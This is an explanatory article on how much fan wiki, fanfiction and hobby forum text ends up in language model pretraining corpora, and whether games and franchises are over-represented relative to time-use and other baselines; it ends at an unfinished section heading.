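# Fan communities in language model training data and their effect on what models associate and write

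## What is fan text, and how does a language model learn from it?

Fan text is the writing that enthusiasts produce about a franchise, a game or a hobby. Most of it appears on three kinds of website. Fan wikis are encyclopedias of a fictional world or a game that fans edit together. Fanfiction archives host amateur stories that use the characters and settings of existing works. Hobby forums are sites where people discuss a shared interest, such as mechanical keyboards or Apple computers. Nearly all of this text is free to read on the open web, and some of it is in the data that developers use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

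Many fan writers object to that use. In their paper on *FICSIM*, a dataset of fan stories for testing how well software judges literary similarity, Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe fan communities' dismay at learning that widely used web data included some fanfiction. Lawyers for Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fanfiction archive, argued before the US Copyright Office that fan authors should be able to keep their work out of training. Whether this text affects a model is a separate question that depends on how models learn.

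### Learning by predicting the next token

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. "Wizard" may be a single token, while a rare surname from a fantasy novel may be split into four. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

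In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the training program takes a passage of real text and checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It then changes the parameters slightly so that this probability would have been higher. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)]

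where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after the first. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what people really wrote. After enough passages in which "You're a wizard," comes before "Harry", the model puts most of its probability on "Harry" at that point.

This formula does not weight tokens by the importance of their subject. A token from a page on medieval tax reform and a token from a page on a minor droid in *Star Wars* each add one term to the sum. Developers do repeat some sources and use less of others, but they usually make those choices by source or by quality, and seldom by how much a subject matters to people.

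The text used in this stage is called the pretraining corpus. Much of it comes from web crawls, in which programs follow links from page to page and save what they find. Common Crawl, a foundation that gives its crawls away, released an archive of 2.2 billion pages in November 2026, totaling 382 tebibytes uncompressed. It had released archives of similar size in most of the preceding months.

A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, menus and duplicate pages, so the people who build a corpus from it use quality filters to decide what to keep. Some filters are simple rules, such as dropping any page that has almost no full sentences or repeats the same line over and over. Others are classifiers, small models that score each page, often by how closely it resembles text the builders already consider good, such as encyclopedia articles or textbooks. Common Crawl has also added quality and category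 labels from IBM's GneissWeb project to its data, so that users can filter by them. Filters probably don't treat all fan text alike, because a wiki article about a starship has the form of an encyclopedia article and a forum thread of one-line replies doesn't, but one would have to measure how any particular filter handles them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about a video game, a base model may answer it or write another question, because questions often follow questions on forum pages. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings or automatic checks of its answers, until it responds helpfully and fairly consistently. A consistent character like this, with its own traits and way of writing, is called a persona.

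Developers design post-training data, whereas nobody reads most of the pages in a pretraining corpus. Fan text therefore enters mainly in pretraining, and chatbot users would notice its effect on the base model only if that effect persists through post-training.

### Why fans write so much

Fan wikis grow because their editors aim for completeness. While a general encyclopedia covers a film series in a few articles, a fan wiki gives a page to each planet, weapon and background character. These pages link to one another and repeat one another's names. Fandom, the company that hosts the best-known of these wikis, advertises 74 pages about *Star Wars* furniture in its undated *Global Fan Communities*.

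Fandom gives its current size as 50 million pages across 250,000 wikis, an average of 200 pages per wiki, with more than 350 million visitors a month. These figures come from *Roblox Jumps To #1 With A Perfect 100* (2025), a Fandom press release that ranks franchises by popularity. The page count may somewhat overstate the amount of fan text, because in material for its twentieth anniversary in 2024, Fandom gave the same 50 million as the total for a portfolio that includes GameSpot, TV Guide and Metacritic, which publish professional news and reviews.

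Fanfiction produces volume in a different way, through long stories that repeatedly reuse the same material. In mid-2026 the front page of AO3 listed 17,880,000 works in more than 79,270 fandoms. A fandom is the community around one source work or, on the archive, the label for that source. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) gives a total of 18 million works by November. Growth is still speeding up. The archive's parent organisation counted 2.1 million new works for 2024 (AO3, 2025) and nearly 2.6 million for 2025, according to its annual summary as cited in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (Keaten, 2026).

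Fan works vary so much in length that the number of works is a poor guide to the number of words. To build a detector for violent stories, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, downloaded all 7,866,512 AO3 works they could reach without a login. In the subsets they selected for the detector, the median length was between 2,100 and 2,500 tokens and the mean was between 7,900 and 10,500. Because the mean is about four times the median, the shorter half of the stories can hold at most about 14 percent of the text. These subsets aren't a random sample of the archive, but the pattern is strong and implies that long works make up most of the fan text a model would see.

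Older archives such as FanFiction.net add to the total. A scrape of that site in early 2017 retrieved about 61.5 billion words of story text from nearly 7 million stories. The scrape was done for *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of how readers' comments help young authors. Among users whose profiles gave an age, 62.3 percent were between 13 and 19.

Fanfiction is repetitive partly by definition. According to *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online* (2019), stories in one fandom share subjects, characters and settings, which makes them good material for comparing texts. They also share tropes, stock situations with fixed names such as "enemies to lovers" or "slow burn" (a romance that takes many chapters to begin). Authors list these names in tags at the head of the story, together with the characters and romantic pairings. In *Crunching the Fandom Numbers*, Destination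 Toast (2026) shows a search for the romantic pairing of Sherlock Holmes and John Watson that returns 76,695 works, up from between ten and twenty thousand in 2013.

Fans write that pairing as "johnlock", "john/sherlock", "s/j" and several other ways, and AO3's volunteers link the variants so that one search finds them all. The tags still vary widely. Wolska and colleagues found 9,705,174 distinct free-form tags, more than there were works.

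One story in the *FICSIM* dataset, for example, is a *Star Wars* story about a clone soldier that runs to 82,212 words in 24 chapters. Its header names five of the franchise's planets and lists 2,375 hits, or visits to the story, which works out to about 35 words of text per visit.

It is less clear how much of AO3 is available to model developers than how large the archive is. AO3 blocked Common Crawl's crawler in December 2022, and Johnson and colleagues chose only stories begun after that date because they were unlikely to be in training data. Works from 2024 and 2025 alone, all of which postdate the block, make up roughly a quarter of the present archive. But the block applies only to Common Crawl, and it doesn't cover copies on other sites. Minkel recounts that when a security incident took AO3 offline from 29 October to 15 November 2026, readers built shared folders and mirror sites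 of other people's stories within days, and the mirrors drew thousands of takedown requests. Crawlers can still collect anything that stayed up on an open page.

Forums accumulate text because their membership turns over. New keyboard hobbyists ask which switches are quiet enough for an office, regulars answer in the hobby's jargon, and a year later other newcomers ask again. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) compares subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, by the fraction of their words that are specific to the community. Forums about hobbies and technology tend to score high. The fraction for the mechanical keyboard forum is 0.086, and its specific words include types of keyboard and names of shops such as "kprepublic". Users' behaviour predicted distinctive language better than a forum's topic did, which suggests that the vocabulary depends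 more on who posts than on the subject. An earlier analysis of Reddit comments from 2013 and 2014, *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (2017), places sports teams and games among the communities whose language is both distinctive and quick to change.

MacRumors (2010), a site for followers of Apple products, reported in August 2010 that its forum had reached one million threads and nearly 11 million posts, with more than 12,000 new posts a day that July. This count is sixteen years old, so it gives only a rough idea of how much one busy forum can produce and isn't comparable to the 2025 and 2026 figures for wikis and fanfiction.

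### Terms for measuring fan text

*Text share* is the fraction of a corpus's tokens that comes from a given source or topic. If one token in every 10,000 comes from discussions of mechanical keyboards, their text share is 0.01 percent. Text share is measured by counting tokens, because it can't be calculated from site statistics. Dividing Fandom's 50 million pages by the 2.2 billion in Common Crawl's latest archive gives 2.3 percent, but a crawl collects only some of a site's pages, the pages differ in length, and filters then remove many of them.

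*Real-world salience* is how much a subject matters outside the corpus, by a stated measure such as time spent, recognition or readership. If people spend one of every million minutes of leisure on mechanical keyboards, the hobby's salience by time spent is 0.0001 percent.

The *over-representation ratio* is the first of these quantities divided by the second:

over-representation ratio = text share ÷ share of real-world salience

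With the invented figures for keyboards, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.0001, or 100. A ratio of 1 would mean that the subject's share of the corpus equals its share of people's leisure time. The choice of measure can change the ratio a great deal, so a ratio is close to meaningless unless its measure is stated. For example, almost everyone has heard of Sherlock Holmes but few people spend an hour a week on him, so the same amount of text about him could look modest when measured against recognition and excessive when measured against time.

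*Density* is how often a term or fact recurs within one community's text. The 76,695 works about Holmes and Watson as a couple repeatedly use the two names together and repeat the claim that the men are in love, which Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote. Density is independent of text share. A tiny forum about one product has a high density for that product's name but almost no share of the corpus.

A *source cue* is a word, spelling or format in a prompt that is much more common in one kind of text than in others. For example, a prompt that opens with an age rating, an archive warning and a list of romantic pairings has the layout of an AO3 story header, which very few other documents share. Since a model predicts from the tokens so far, a source cue raises the probability of the text that usually follows it in that kind of writing.

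### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often conflate three claims about fan text in training data, none of which implies the next: that there is a lot of it, that there is more of it than its subjects deserve, and that it changes what models say.

Site statistics are some evidence that fan text is plentiful on the web, but they don't establish that it is plentiful in a training corpus, because sites can block crawlers, as AO3 does with Common Crawl. Establishing that requires counting the fan text tokens that remain in the corpus after filtering.

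To show that the amount of fan text about a subject exceeds the subject's importance, we need a measure of importance from outside the corpus. By that measure, some subjects could easily turn out not to be overrepresented. People have written an enormous amount about Harry Potter, but an enormous number of people have read the books, so the amount of text may be roughly in proportion. The background details of *Star Wars* are more likely to be overrepresented.

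The claim that fan text affects what models write is the hardest to support. The strongest evidence would come from training two models on corpora that differ only in their fan text and comparing the outputs. Tracing an output to a phrase that appears almost nowhere outside one fan source is weaker evidence, and a striking output alone is weaker still. A chatbot that mentions an obscure *Star Wars* planet may have learned the name from a fan wiki, but the name also appears in film reviews, game guides and licensed novels.

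A subject can also have a very high over-representation ratio but no visible effect, because few users write prompts that involve it or because post-training has removed the habit. Conversely, if a nickname occurs on only one small forum, anything a model has learned about it came from that forum, even though the forum's text share is close to zero.

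## How much of the training data is fan text?

Fan text probably makes up a few percent of the tokens in the open corpora that researchers have audited. The evidence is indirect, because the audits count links to particular sites or text on broad topics such as games, rather than text written by fans.

### WebText and Reddit votes

One of the earliest counts covers WebText, the corpus of about 40 gigabytes on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 most frequent domains in the corpus, and *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022) reproduces the top 50. Wikia, a wiki host now called Fandom, is eighth, just behind the Washington Post and just ahead of the BBC and the Guardian. Steam, an online shop for computer games, is 25th. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Magic: The Gathering* and *Dungeons & Dragons*, is 31st. MyAnimeList, a database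 and forum for fans of Japanese animation, is 48th, one place above Microsoft.

Wikia ranks so high because of how OpenAI chose pages. OpenAI wanted better text than a raw web crawl provides, so it used Reddit votes to find it. According to *WebText Background* from OpenWebText2, an open re-creation of the corpus, OpenAI kept every link submitted to Reddit up to December 2017 that had a score of 3 or more. A Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so two more upvotes were enough.

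That threshold was the same in every forum, so two votes from players of a single game counted as much as two votes in a forum about world news. Game forums often link to wikis because players use them to look things up. OpenAI also removed Wikipedia from WebText because the company already had a separate copy, which left Wikia as the only encyclopedia among the top 50 domains.

Thompson estimates Wikia's share at 0.7 percent by dividing its roughly 310,000 links by the corpus's 45 million. He converts this to about 105 million tokens, a less reliable figure because it assumes that every link led to the same amount of text. Google has the largest share of links, at 3.4 percent, but many of them lead to maps, videos or search results with hardly any text. Wiki articles are mostly text, so Wikia's share of the tokens may well have been higher than its share of the links.

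OpenAI used an expanded version of WebText for GPT-3 in 2020, but WebText supplied only 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens available. Filtered pages from Common Crawl supplied 410 billion. Since then, the amount of fan text in a typical corpus has depended mostly on which pages the crawl contains and which of them the filters keep.

### Why C4's largest sites include no fan wiki

C4, Google's filtered English version of Common Crawl, has 156 billion tokens. Jesse Dodge and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI ranked its 25 largest websites, and none of them is a fan site. In Thompson's list of these sites, which leaves out Wikipedia, Google Patents comes first with 750 million tokens, followed by the New York Times with 100 million. Most of the others are newspapers, scientific publishers and patent or legal databases, and the last is the US radio network NPR with 52 million.

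Much of the apparent contrast with WebText may come from how websites were counted. The C4 ranking treats each subdomain, such as "starwars" in "starwars.fandom.com", as a separate website. Google Patents and the case-law section of the legal site FindLaw therefore have their own entries. Blogspot and WordPress, third and sixth in WebText, don't appear in the C4 ranking because each of their blogs has its own subdomain. Each Fandom wiki does too, so a single wiki would have needed more than 52 million tokens to make the list.

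The absence of fan wikis from C4's top 25 sites is not evidence that C4 contains few of them. As a rough calculation, if Wikia's share of C4 were 0.7 percent, the same as its share of WebText's links, it would have contributed about 1.1 billion tokens, more than Google Patents. If that text were spread evenly over just 22 wikis, each would still rank below NPR. Wikia's real share is probably lower, because Google didn't select C4's pages by Reddit votes.

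The top of a ranking also covers very little of the corpus. Thompson's 23 sites together hold 1.4 percent of C4's tokens. The Washington Post's ranking of C4's sites goes much further down, with Patreon, where supporters pay creators a monthly fee, at number 2,398. But it ranks sites individually, so one would still have to add up thousands of small ones to calculate fan text's share.

### Why The Pile left fanfiction out

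The builders of the Pile, an open corpus of about 825 gigabytes from the research group EleutherAI, considered including fanfiction as a separate source. In their 2020 paper on the corpus, Gao, Biderman and colleagues wrote that FanFiction.net and AO3 held hundreds of gigabytes of stories, which they saw as a valuable untapped resource because most datasets contained very little short fiction. They left the stories out for logistical reasons, as other data were easier to obtain.

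The Pile very likely contains some fan text anyway. The largest of its 22 components is 227 gigabytes of Common Crawl pages, and another is the 63-gigabyte OpenWebText2, which selects pages by Reddit score, as WebText did. The Pile also has a small component of self-published novels, which are amateur fiction but not fan text because their writers invented their own characters. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, was trained only on such novels. Of the 11,038 books in that dataset, 26 percent were romances and 5 percent were about vampires, so a model's tendency toward amateur romance does not necessarily come from fanfiction.

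### The topics of a cleaned crawl

Lists of large sites are less useful for a corpus from a general crawl, because the text comes from so many places. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18,500 site names with more than 1,000 pages each, and another 14.7 million with fewer, in a sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. It therefore sorted the pages by topic.

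The researchers defined 24 topics, such as Games or Health, and 24 formats, such as News Article or Comment Section. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, the text and URL of each page in a sample and had it choose one topic and one format. Running that model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller 140-million-parameter model to imitate its choices. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a cheaper Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the large one.

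Wettig and colleagues checked the small model on pages where the large one was at least 75 percent confident. For topics, these were 86 percent of the test pages, and the two models agreed on 93.5 percent of them. That is accurate enough to compare broad shares, although the check leaves out the pages that were hardest to classify. It also measures agreement with another language model, which could itself misclassify pages.

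In this corpus, Games make up 3.0 percent of the tokens, Entertainment 8.1 percent, Home and Hobbies 5.9 percent and Literature 4.9 percent. For comparison, Science and Technology makes up 4.1 percent and Health 6.5 percent. The next section considers whether 3 percent is a lot for games, which depends on how much games matter to people.

None of these topics measures fan text. Games includes board games and video games but also gambling, so online casino pages count towards the 3.0 percent, along with reviews and shops. Home and Hobbies covers toys and collecting, but also furniture and real estate. Entertainment includes celebrities and nightlife.

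Literature is the most misleading of the four for this purpose, because it covers writing about literature, along with linguistics and philosophy. The labelling instructions classify a story by its subject, so a book excerpt about a first date, to use their example, belongs under Social Life. A romance about Sherlock Holmes and John Watson could end up under Social Life, Entertainment or Adult. A mechanical keyboard forum would most likely fall under Hardware, which has 2.1 percent.

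The formats are more informative about fan text. Creative Writing, which covers short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics, makes up 1.9 percent of the corpus. Nearly all fanfiction should have that label, so its share is unlikely to be much above 2 percent. It is probably well below that, because lyrics and original stories are so common online. Most fan wiki articles would count as Knowledge Articles (3.6 percent), and most forum threads as Comment Sections (8.3 percent).

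One can combine the two sets of labels to get a rough estimate. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, meaning that knowing a page's topic tells one little about its format. If they were fully independent, then:

- Encyclopedic articles on games and entertainment would make up 3.6 percent of 11.1 percent, or about 0.4 percent of the corpus.
- Comment sections on games, entertainment, and home and hobbies would make up 8.3 percent of 17.0 percent, or about 1.4 percent.
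- All creative writing on any topic would add 1.9 percent.

The total is 3.7 percent, a crude sum with errors in both directions. It counts Wikipedia's articles about films, readers' comments under celebrity news, and all song lyrics as fan text. But it leaves out forums about sports and computers, and it assumes that people discuss games in forums no more than they discuss anything else, which is doubtful. Still, a share of a few percent seems plausible for this corpus, while 10 percent seems too high.

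### Quality filters change the shares in opposite directions

The corpus behind these figures had been cleaned with simple rules and deduplicated. Developers often then score each page with a quality classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues applied two well-known classifiers to the same 200 billion tokens and kept the roughly 30 billion that scored highest on each.

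| Percentage of tokens | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu classifier | After DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Home and Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Science and Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Comment Section (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative Writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Knowledge Article (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

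The FineWeb-Edu classifier is a small model trained to reproduce Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational web pages are. Selecting the pages it rates highly keeps 15 percent of all text but only about 3 percent of text about games, so the share of the corpus that is about games falls from 3.0 to 0.6 percent.

The DCLM classifier instead scores text by how closely it resembles a set of examples. Most of these are conversations with GPT-4, and others come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With this classifier, the share of Games rises to 4.7 percent, and about 24 percent of the original text about games survives. The share of Creative Writing nearly triples, and roughly 43 percent of the original text in that category survives.

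The choice of examples probably accounts for much of this. A popular Reddit answer is more like other forum posts than like a textbook, and a chatbot's conversational prose may be closer to fiction than to a product page. If this is right, Reddit's users influenced both WebText, where their votes selected the pages, and DCLM, where their writing helps define what a good page looks like.

Both classifiers reduce Home and Hobbies by about half or more. They also reduce Sports and Fitness, from 7.3 percent to 1.5 percent with FineWeb-Edu and 3.8 percent with DCLM. So the DCLM classifier favours games, stories and discussion, but not fan topics in general.

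The effect of filtering on fan text also depends on the text's format. FineWeb-Edu more than quadruples the share of Knowledge Articles and halves that of Comment Sections. A carefully written wiki article about a game may therefore pass when a forum thread about the same game fails, though the low total for Games implies that few such articles do. The DCLM classifier reduces product pages from 11.5 to 2.8 percent of the corpus, so the text about games that it keeps probably contains a smaller proportion of product pages and more discussion than the original. If so, the share of fan text has grown faster than the share of text about games.

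Topic shares capture only part of what a classifier selects. Wettig and colleagues also trained models on random pages, matching the proportions of topics and formats that each classifier had produced. The proportions alone reproduced 84 percent of the average improvement on benchmarks for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35 percent for DCLM. Much of the DCLM classifier's effect must therefore come from its choice among pages of the same topic and format, which the shares don't measure. For example, two corpora could each have 4.7 percent of their text about games, with that text coming largely from casino pages in one and from wikis in the other.

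### DCLM at full size

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 24 topics to a version of the DCLM corpus with 5 trillion tokens. It reports 230 billion tokens on Games (4.6 percent), 442 billion on Entertainment (8.8 percent), 365 billion on Literature (7.3 percent), 161 billion on History and Geography (3.2 percent) and 127 billion on Home and Hobbies (2.5 percent).

These shares are close to those Wettig and colleagues obtained by applying the DCLM classifier to their smaller sample. The agreement shows that the smaller sample's results weren't just due to chance, though it isn't fully independent confirmation because both groups used the same labeling scheme.

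DCLM contains about 43 percent more text on games than on history and geography. Its text on games is larger than all of C4 and about 23 times as large as the 10-billion-token copy of Wikipedia that Chen and colleagues used. Even if fans wrote only a tenth of the text on games, that would be 23 billion tokens, more than twice as much as that copy of Wikipedia.

DCLM draws on crawls from before 2023, so nearly all of it predates AO3's decision to block Common Crawl. DCLM may therefore contain a larger share of creative writing than a corpus of recent pages would.

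### What data mixing does to these topics

After filtering, developers decide how heavily to sample each part of the corpus, a step called data mixing. Chen and colleagues developed a mixing method called Olmix for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They first train many tiny models of 30 million parameters each on different mixtures, then test each model and fit a formula that predicts the test results from the mixture. They use the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted results, subject to a limit on how often the training may repeat any text.

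The data pool in the experiments contained DCLM, computer code, scientific PDFs, mathematics and Wikipedia. Sampling everything in proportion to its size would make web text on games 3.7 percent of the mixture. One version of the method, which recomputed the whole mixture each time the pool changed, reduced this to 1.9 percent. A second version, which saved computation by reusing part of the previous mixture, reduced it to 1.3 percent. Web text on entertainment fell from 7.1 percent to 5.6 percent in the first version and 2.2 percent in the second, and literature fell from 5.8 percent to 4.8 and 2.7 percent.

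Mathematics and code took most of the space. A single mathematics dataset rose from 0.5 to 13.6 percent in both mixtures. Both improved test results by about 12 percent over proportional sampling.

The results for PDFs are odd and are a reason to be cautious about small categories. The version that used less compute raised PDFs about games from 0.04 to 1.0 percent of the mixture, which brings its total for games back up to 2.3 percent. It is hard to see why so many would help a model, and the increase may be noise in the fitted formula. These mixtures also come from experiments with models of one billion parameters and aren't the final recipe for Olmo 3, whose models have 7 and 32 billion. They indicate which way the method shifted the mixture, but not the exact proportions used to train Olmo 3.

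That direction depends on the tests. Chen and colleagues used 52, covering mathematics, code and question answering, and few of the questions in such tests are about video games. In a similar experiment, Wettig and colleagues optimised separate mixtures for two benchmarks. The best mixture for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was only 1.1 percent Home and Hobbies. The best for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, was 16.5 percent. Games fell to 0.9 percent in the MMLU mixture and 1.8 percent in the HellaSwag one. A developer who measured success by conversations about games, or by the quality of fiction, might well get the opposite result.

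### The balance of current corpora

The most recent comparison is in *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, which sorted 50 million documents from each of several open corpora into 26 subject categories. In FineWeb-Edu, the three largest categories account for 48.2 percent of documents, and science and health alone make up more than a third. Arts and Entertainment dominates in DCLM and in Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia. Entertainment also remains one of the main subjects in Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute carefully curated for Olmo 3. The Arts and Entertainment and the Computers and Electronics categories together account for 26.4 percent of its documents.

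Li and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each corpus, which measures how evenly its documents are spread over the categories. The spread in FineWeb-Edu is equivalent to about 13 categories of equal size, compared with about 20 for DCLM and 22 for unfiltered Common Crawl. Training on DCLM therefore exposes a model to nearly the full range of subjects on the web, including the ones fans write about, while FineWeb-Edu covers a much narrower selection.

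The researchers also named their own corpus CuraWeb, and they tracked how each step of building it changed the mix of subjects. Cleaning rules, which the group had deliberately made more lenient than usual, removed about a tenth of the documents and barely changed the mix. A model that scored the quality of the writing then removed documents about games and online communities at well above the average rate. According to Li and colleagues, it rejected documents mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise. This suggests that text about games was removed more often because much of it is messy.

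In the final step, the group sampled documents partly by their educational and practical value. Arts and Entertainment was the largest category before this step, with 9.3 percent. Afterwards Health was the largest, with 9.1 percent, and Arts and Entertainment was still among the top three.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' percentages for DCLM, because Li and colleagues count documents rather than tokens. Most fanfiction text is in long works, so fanfiction will look smaller in a count of documents.

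### What a direct count would need

The leading laboratories publish no comparable figures for their current models. Thompson complained in 2022 that documentation was getting worse, and OpenAI's old list of WebText domains is more detailed than anything similar it has released for its recent models. Wettig and colleagues mention that Meta used classifiers to reduce "over-represented" data for Llama 3. Meta's report gives arts and entertainment as an example of an over-represented category, but doesn't include that category's share before or after the reduction.

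Estimates from open corpora don't transfer easily to these models. Switching between two popular classifiers changes the share of text about games by a factor of almost eight, and outsiders don't know which classifiers a laboratory uses or how it mixes the data afterwards.

Fan text in an open corpus, however, can be counted directly. The WebText list already gives a count of links for one host, Wikia. Counting all fan text would start with the address of every page and a way to group pages by site. For C4, the public dataset *c4 urls en* supplies both. It lists each page's address next to the name of its site, with subdomains merged, so all of Fandom's wikis would appear under one name, which would solve the problem with the top 25.

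The next requirement is a list of fan sites, which is hard to compile because many sites host both fan text and other text. For example, the dataset includes the address of a forum thread at slimdevices.com. Slim Devices made network music players, and the people who wrote in its forum were largely enthusiasts who owned one. Their threads are fan text, but the company's product pages aren't, and merging the subdomains groups them together. Blogspot, WordPress and Reddit also host both fans and everyone else. For such mixed sites, one would have to classify each subdomain or forum separately, or classify individual pages.

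To turn a page count into a share of the text, one would also need to look up each page's text and run it through a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

A random sample would be enough to estimate the share of fan text on the 14.7 million small sites, which are too many to check by hand. If fan text made up 1 percent of pages, a sample of 10,000 pages would contain about 100 fan pages, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points either way. The margin for its share of tokens would be wider, because a few very long stories could change the result. Repeating the count after each filter would show which kinds of fan text remain, while topic labels give only an indication.

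## Is that more than the subjects' importance would warrant?

Games make up 4.6 percent of the tokens in DCLM, about 1.7 times their share of Americans' waking time. With other defensible measures of importance, the ratio ranges from 0.6 to almost 6. The case for over-representation is stronger for the details of particular franchises than for games as a whole.

### Four baselines

People who call a subject over-represented usually have one of four baselines in mind, often without saying which.

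Time is the easiest measure of importance to work with. Everyone has 24 hours a day, and shares of time add up to 100 percent, as shares of a corpus do. But people don't write about things in proportion to how long they spend on them. They sleep for nine hours a day and write little about it, while a tax return may take one afternoon a year and require a lot of explanation.

Readership, measured by page views for example, may be a better baseline for how much text a subject should have. By this baseline, the *Star Wars* story with about 35 words of text per visit looks heavily over-represented, while a page that thousands of players consult every day does not. But page views depend partly on how much has been written. A wiki with a page for every weapon attracts people searching for details that a general encyclopedia doesn't cover, so subjects with a lot of text also look more popular.

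Another measure of importance is the share of people who have heard of a subject. This is a reasonable guide to what a general-purpose chatbot should know about, but it can't exceed 100 percent. If 95 percent of people know Sherlock Holmes and 19 percent know some minor detective, recognition differs by a factor of five, while the amount of text about them may differ by a factor of thousands. People can also recognise a name without caring about it.

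The last baseline is how much a subject affects people's lives, which is probably what most people who complain about fan text have in mind. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill someone, unlike a wrong answer about a starship. These effects have no natural unit, though, and a subject with serious consequences doesn't necessarily need much text. A few accurate pages may be enough to state a safe dose.

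### Games measured against time

The best figures on time come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Interviewers phoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025 and had them go through the previous day, activity by activity. A government shutdown left a gap of six weeks in the autumn. The detailed results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*, give an average of 0.40 hours a day for playing games and 9.03 hours for sleep. So:

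- waking time = 24 − 9.03 = 14.97 hours
- games' share of waking time = 0.40 ÷ 14.97 = 2.7 percent
- over-representation ratio = 4.6 ÷ 2.7 = 1.7

Comparing games' share of leisure text with their share of leisure time gives a different answer, a ratio of about 2. Games make up about 16 percent of DCLM's text on games, entertainment, literature, social life and sports, calculated from Chen and colleagues' token counts, and 7.8 percent of the 5.16 hours a day that Americans spend on leisure and sports. Dividing games' 4.6 percent share of all text by 7.8 percent gives 0.6, which makes games look under-represented, but that comparison is less fair because it sets a share of all text against a share of only part of people's time.

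The ratio also depends on whose time one counts and in which year. It is 1.3 for men, who average 0.55 hours of games a day, and 2.7 for women, who average 0.25. DCLM's pages date from before 2023, when people played less. The Daily Herald reported that the same survey found about 15 minutes of games a day in 2016 and 10 minutes in 2003. If people slept as long then as now, the ratio would be about 2.8 with the 2016 figure and 4.1 with the 2003 one.

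The games industry's own figures give the opposite result. The Entertainment Software Association's *Two-Thirds of Americans Play Video Games Every Week* (2026) reports that 212.3 million Americans play each week. MMOHuts' *ESA Says 212 Million Americans Played Games in 2025* (2026) reports that players in the underlying survey of 13,545 people play for an average of 12 hours a week. Since two-thirds of Americans play, the average across all Americans is 8 hours a week, or 1.14 hours a day. That is 7.6 percent of waking time, which lowers the ratio to 0.6.

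Part of the gap between 0.40 and 1.14 hours comes from how the two surveys work. The government's survey counts only a person's main activity, so it misses a phone game played in front of the television. It also leaves out children under 15, while the industry's survey includes children as young as five. The industry's figure comes from a trade association, which has an interest in high numbers. The government's figure seems more reliable for time people devote to games, but it probably understates how much they play.

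The choice of filter matters more than the choice of survey. Games make up 3.0 percent of Wettig and colleagues' unfiltered sample, which is 1.1 times their share of waking time according to the official figure. They make up 0.6 percent of the text selected by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, or 0.2 times their share of waking time.

### Other subjects and other baselines

A ratio of 1.7 is hard to interpret without ratios for other subjects, so the table shows the same calculation for seven of DCLM's topics, each matched with the closest activity in the time-use survey. The matches are rough. For example, the entertainment topic covers music and celebrities as well as television.

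| Topic in DCLM | Percent of tokens | Closest activity | Percent of waking time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 7.9 | Health self-care and medical services | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| Religion | 5.6 | Religious and spiritual activities | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Literature | 7.3 | Reading for personal interest | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Games | 4.6 | Playing games | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Sports and Fitness | 3.9 | Sports, exercise and recreation | 2.5 | 1.6 |
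| Entertainment | 8.8 | Watching television | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Food and Dining | 2.1 | Eating, drinking and preparing food | 11.2 | 0.2 |

Relative to the time people spend on each, health is far more over-represented in DCLM than games are. Hardly anyone would say DCLM has too much text about health, so people must mean more by importance than time spent.

Judging importance by consequences reverses the order. DCLM has 1.7 times as much text about health as about games, and many people would say that health matters far more than 1.7 times as much. If it matters ten times as much and health's own share is about right, games should make up 0.8 percent of the corpus, and their actual share is almost 6 times that. The factor of ten is invented, but any ratio based on consequences needs a judgment of this kind. Games make up 0.6 percent of FineWeb-Edu, which would satisfy even this standard.

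Games and sports are almost equal by time, but not by number of participants. On an average day, 24.1 percent of Americans take part in or attend sports or exercise, while 15.3 percent play games as a main activity. DCLM therefore has about 1.8 times as much text per daily participant for games as for sports. Games have fewer participants, but they play for longer, averaging 2.6 hours on the days they play.

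So there is some evidence that DCLM over-represents games, but the excess is modest by the most natural measure and depends heavily on the filter. These ratios also cover all text about games, not only what fans wrote.

### One fictional couple and an encyclopedia

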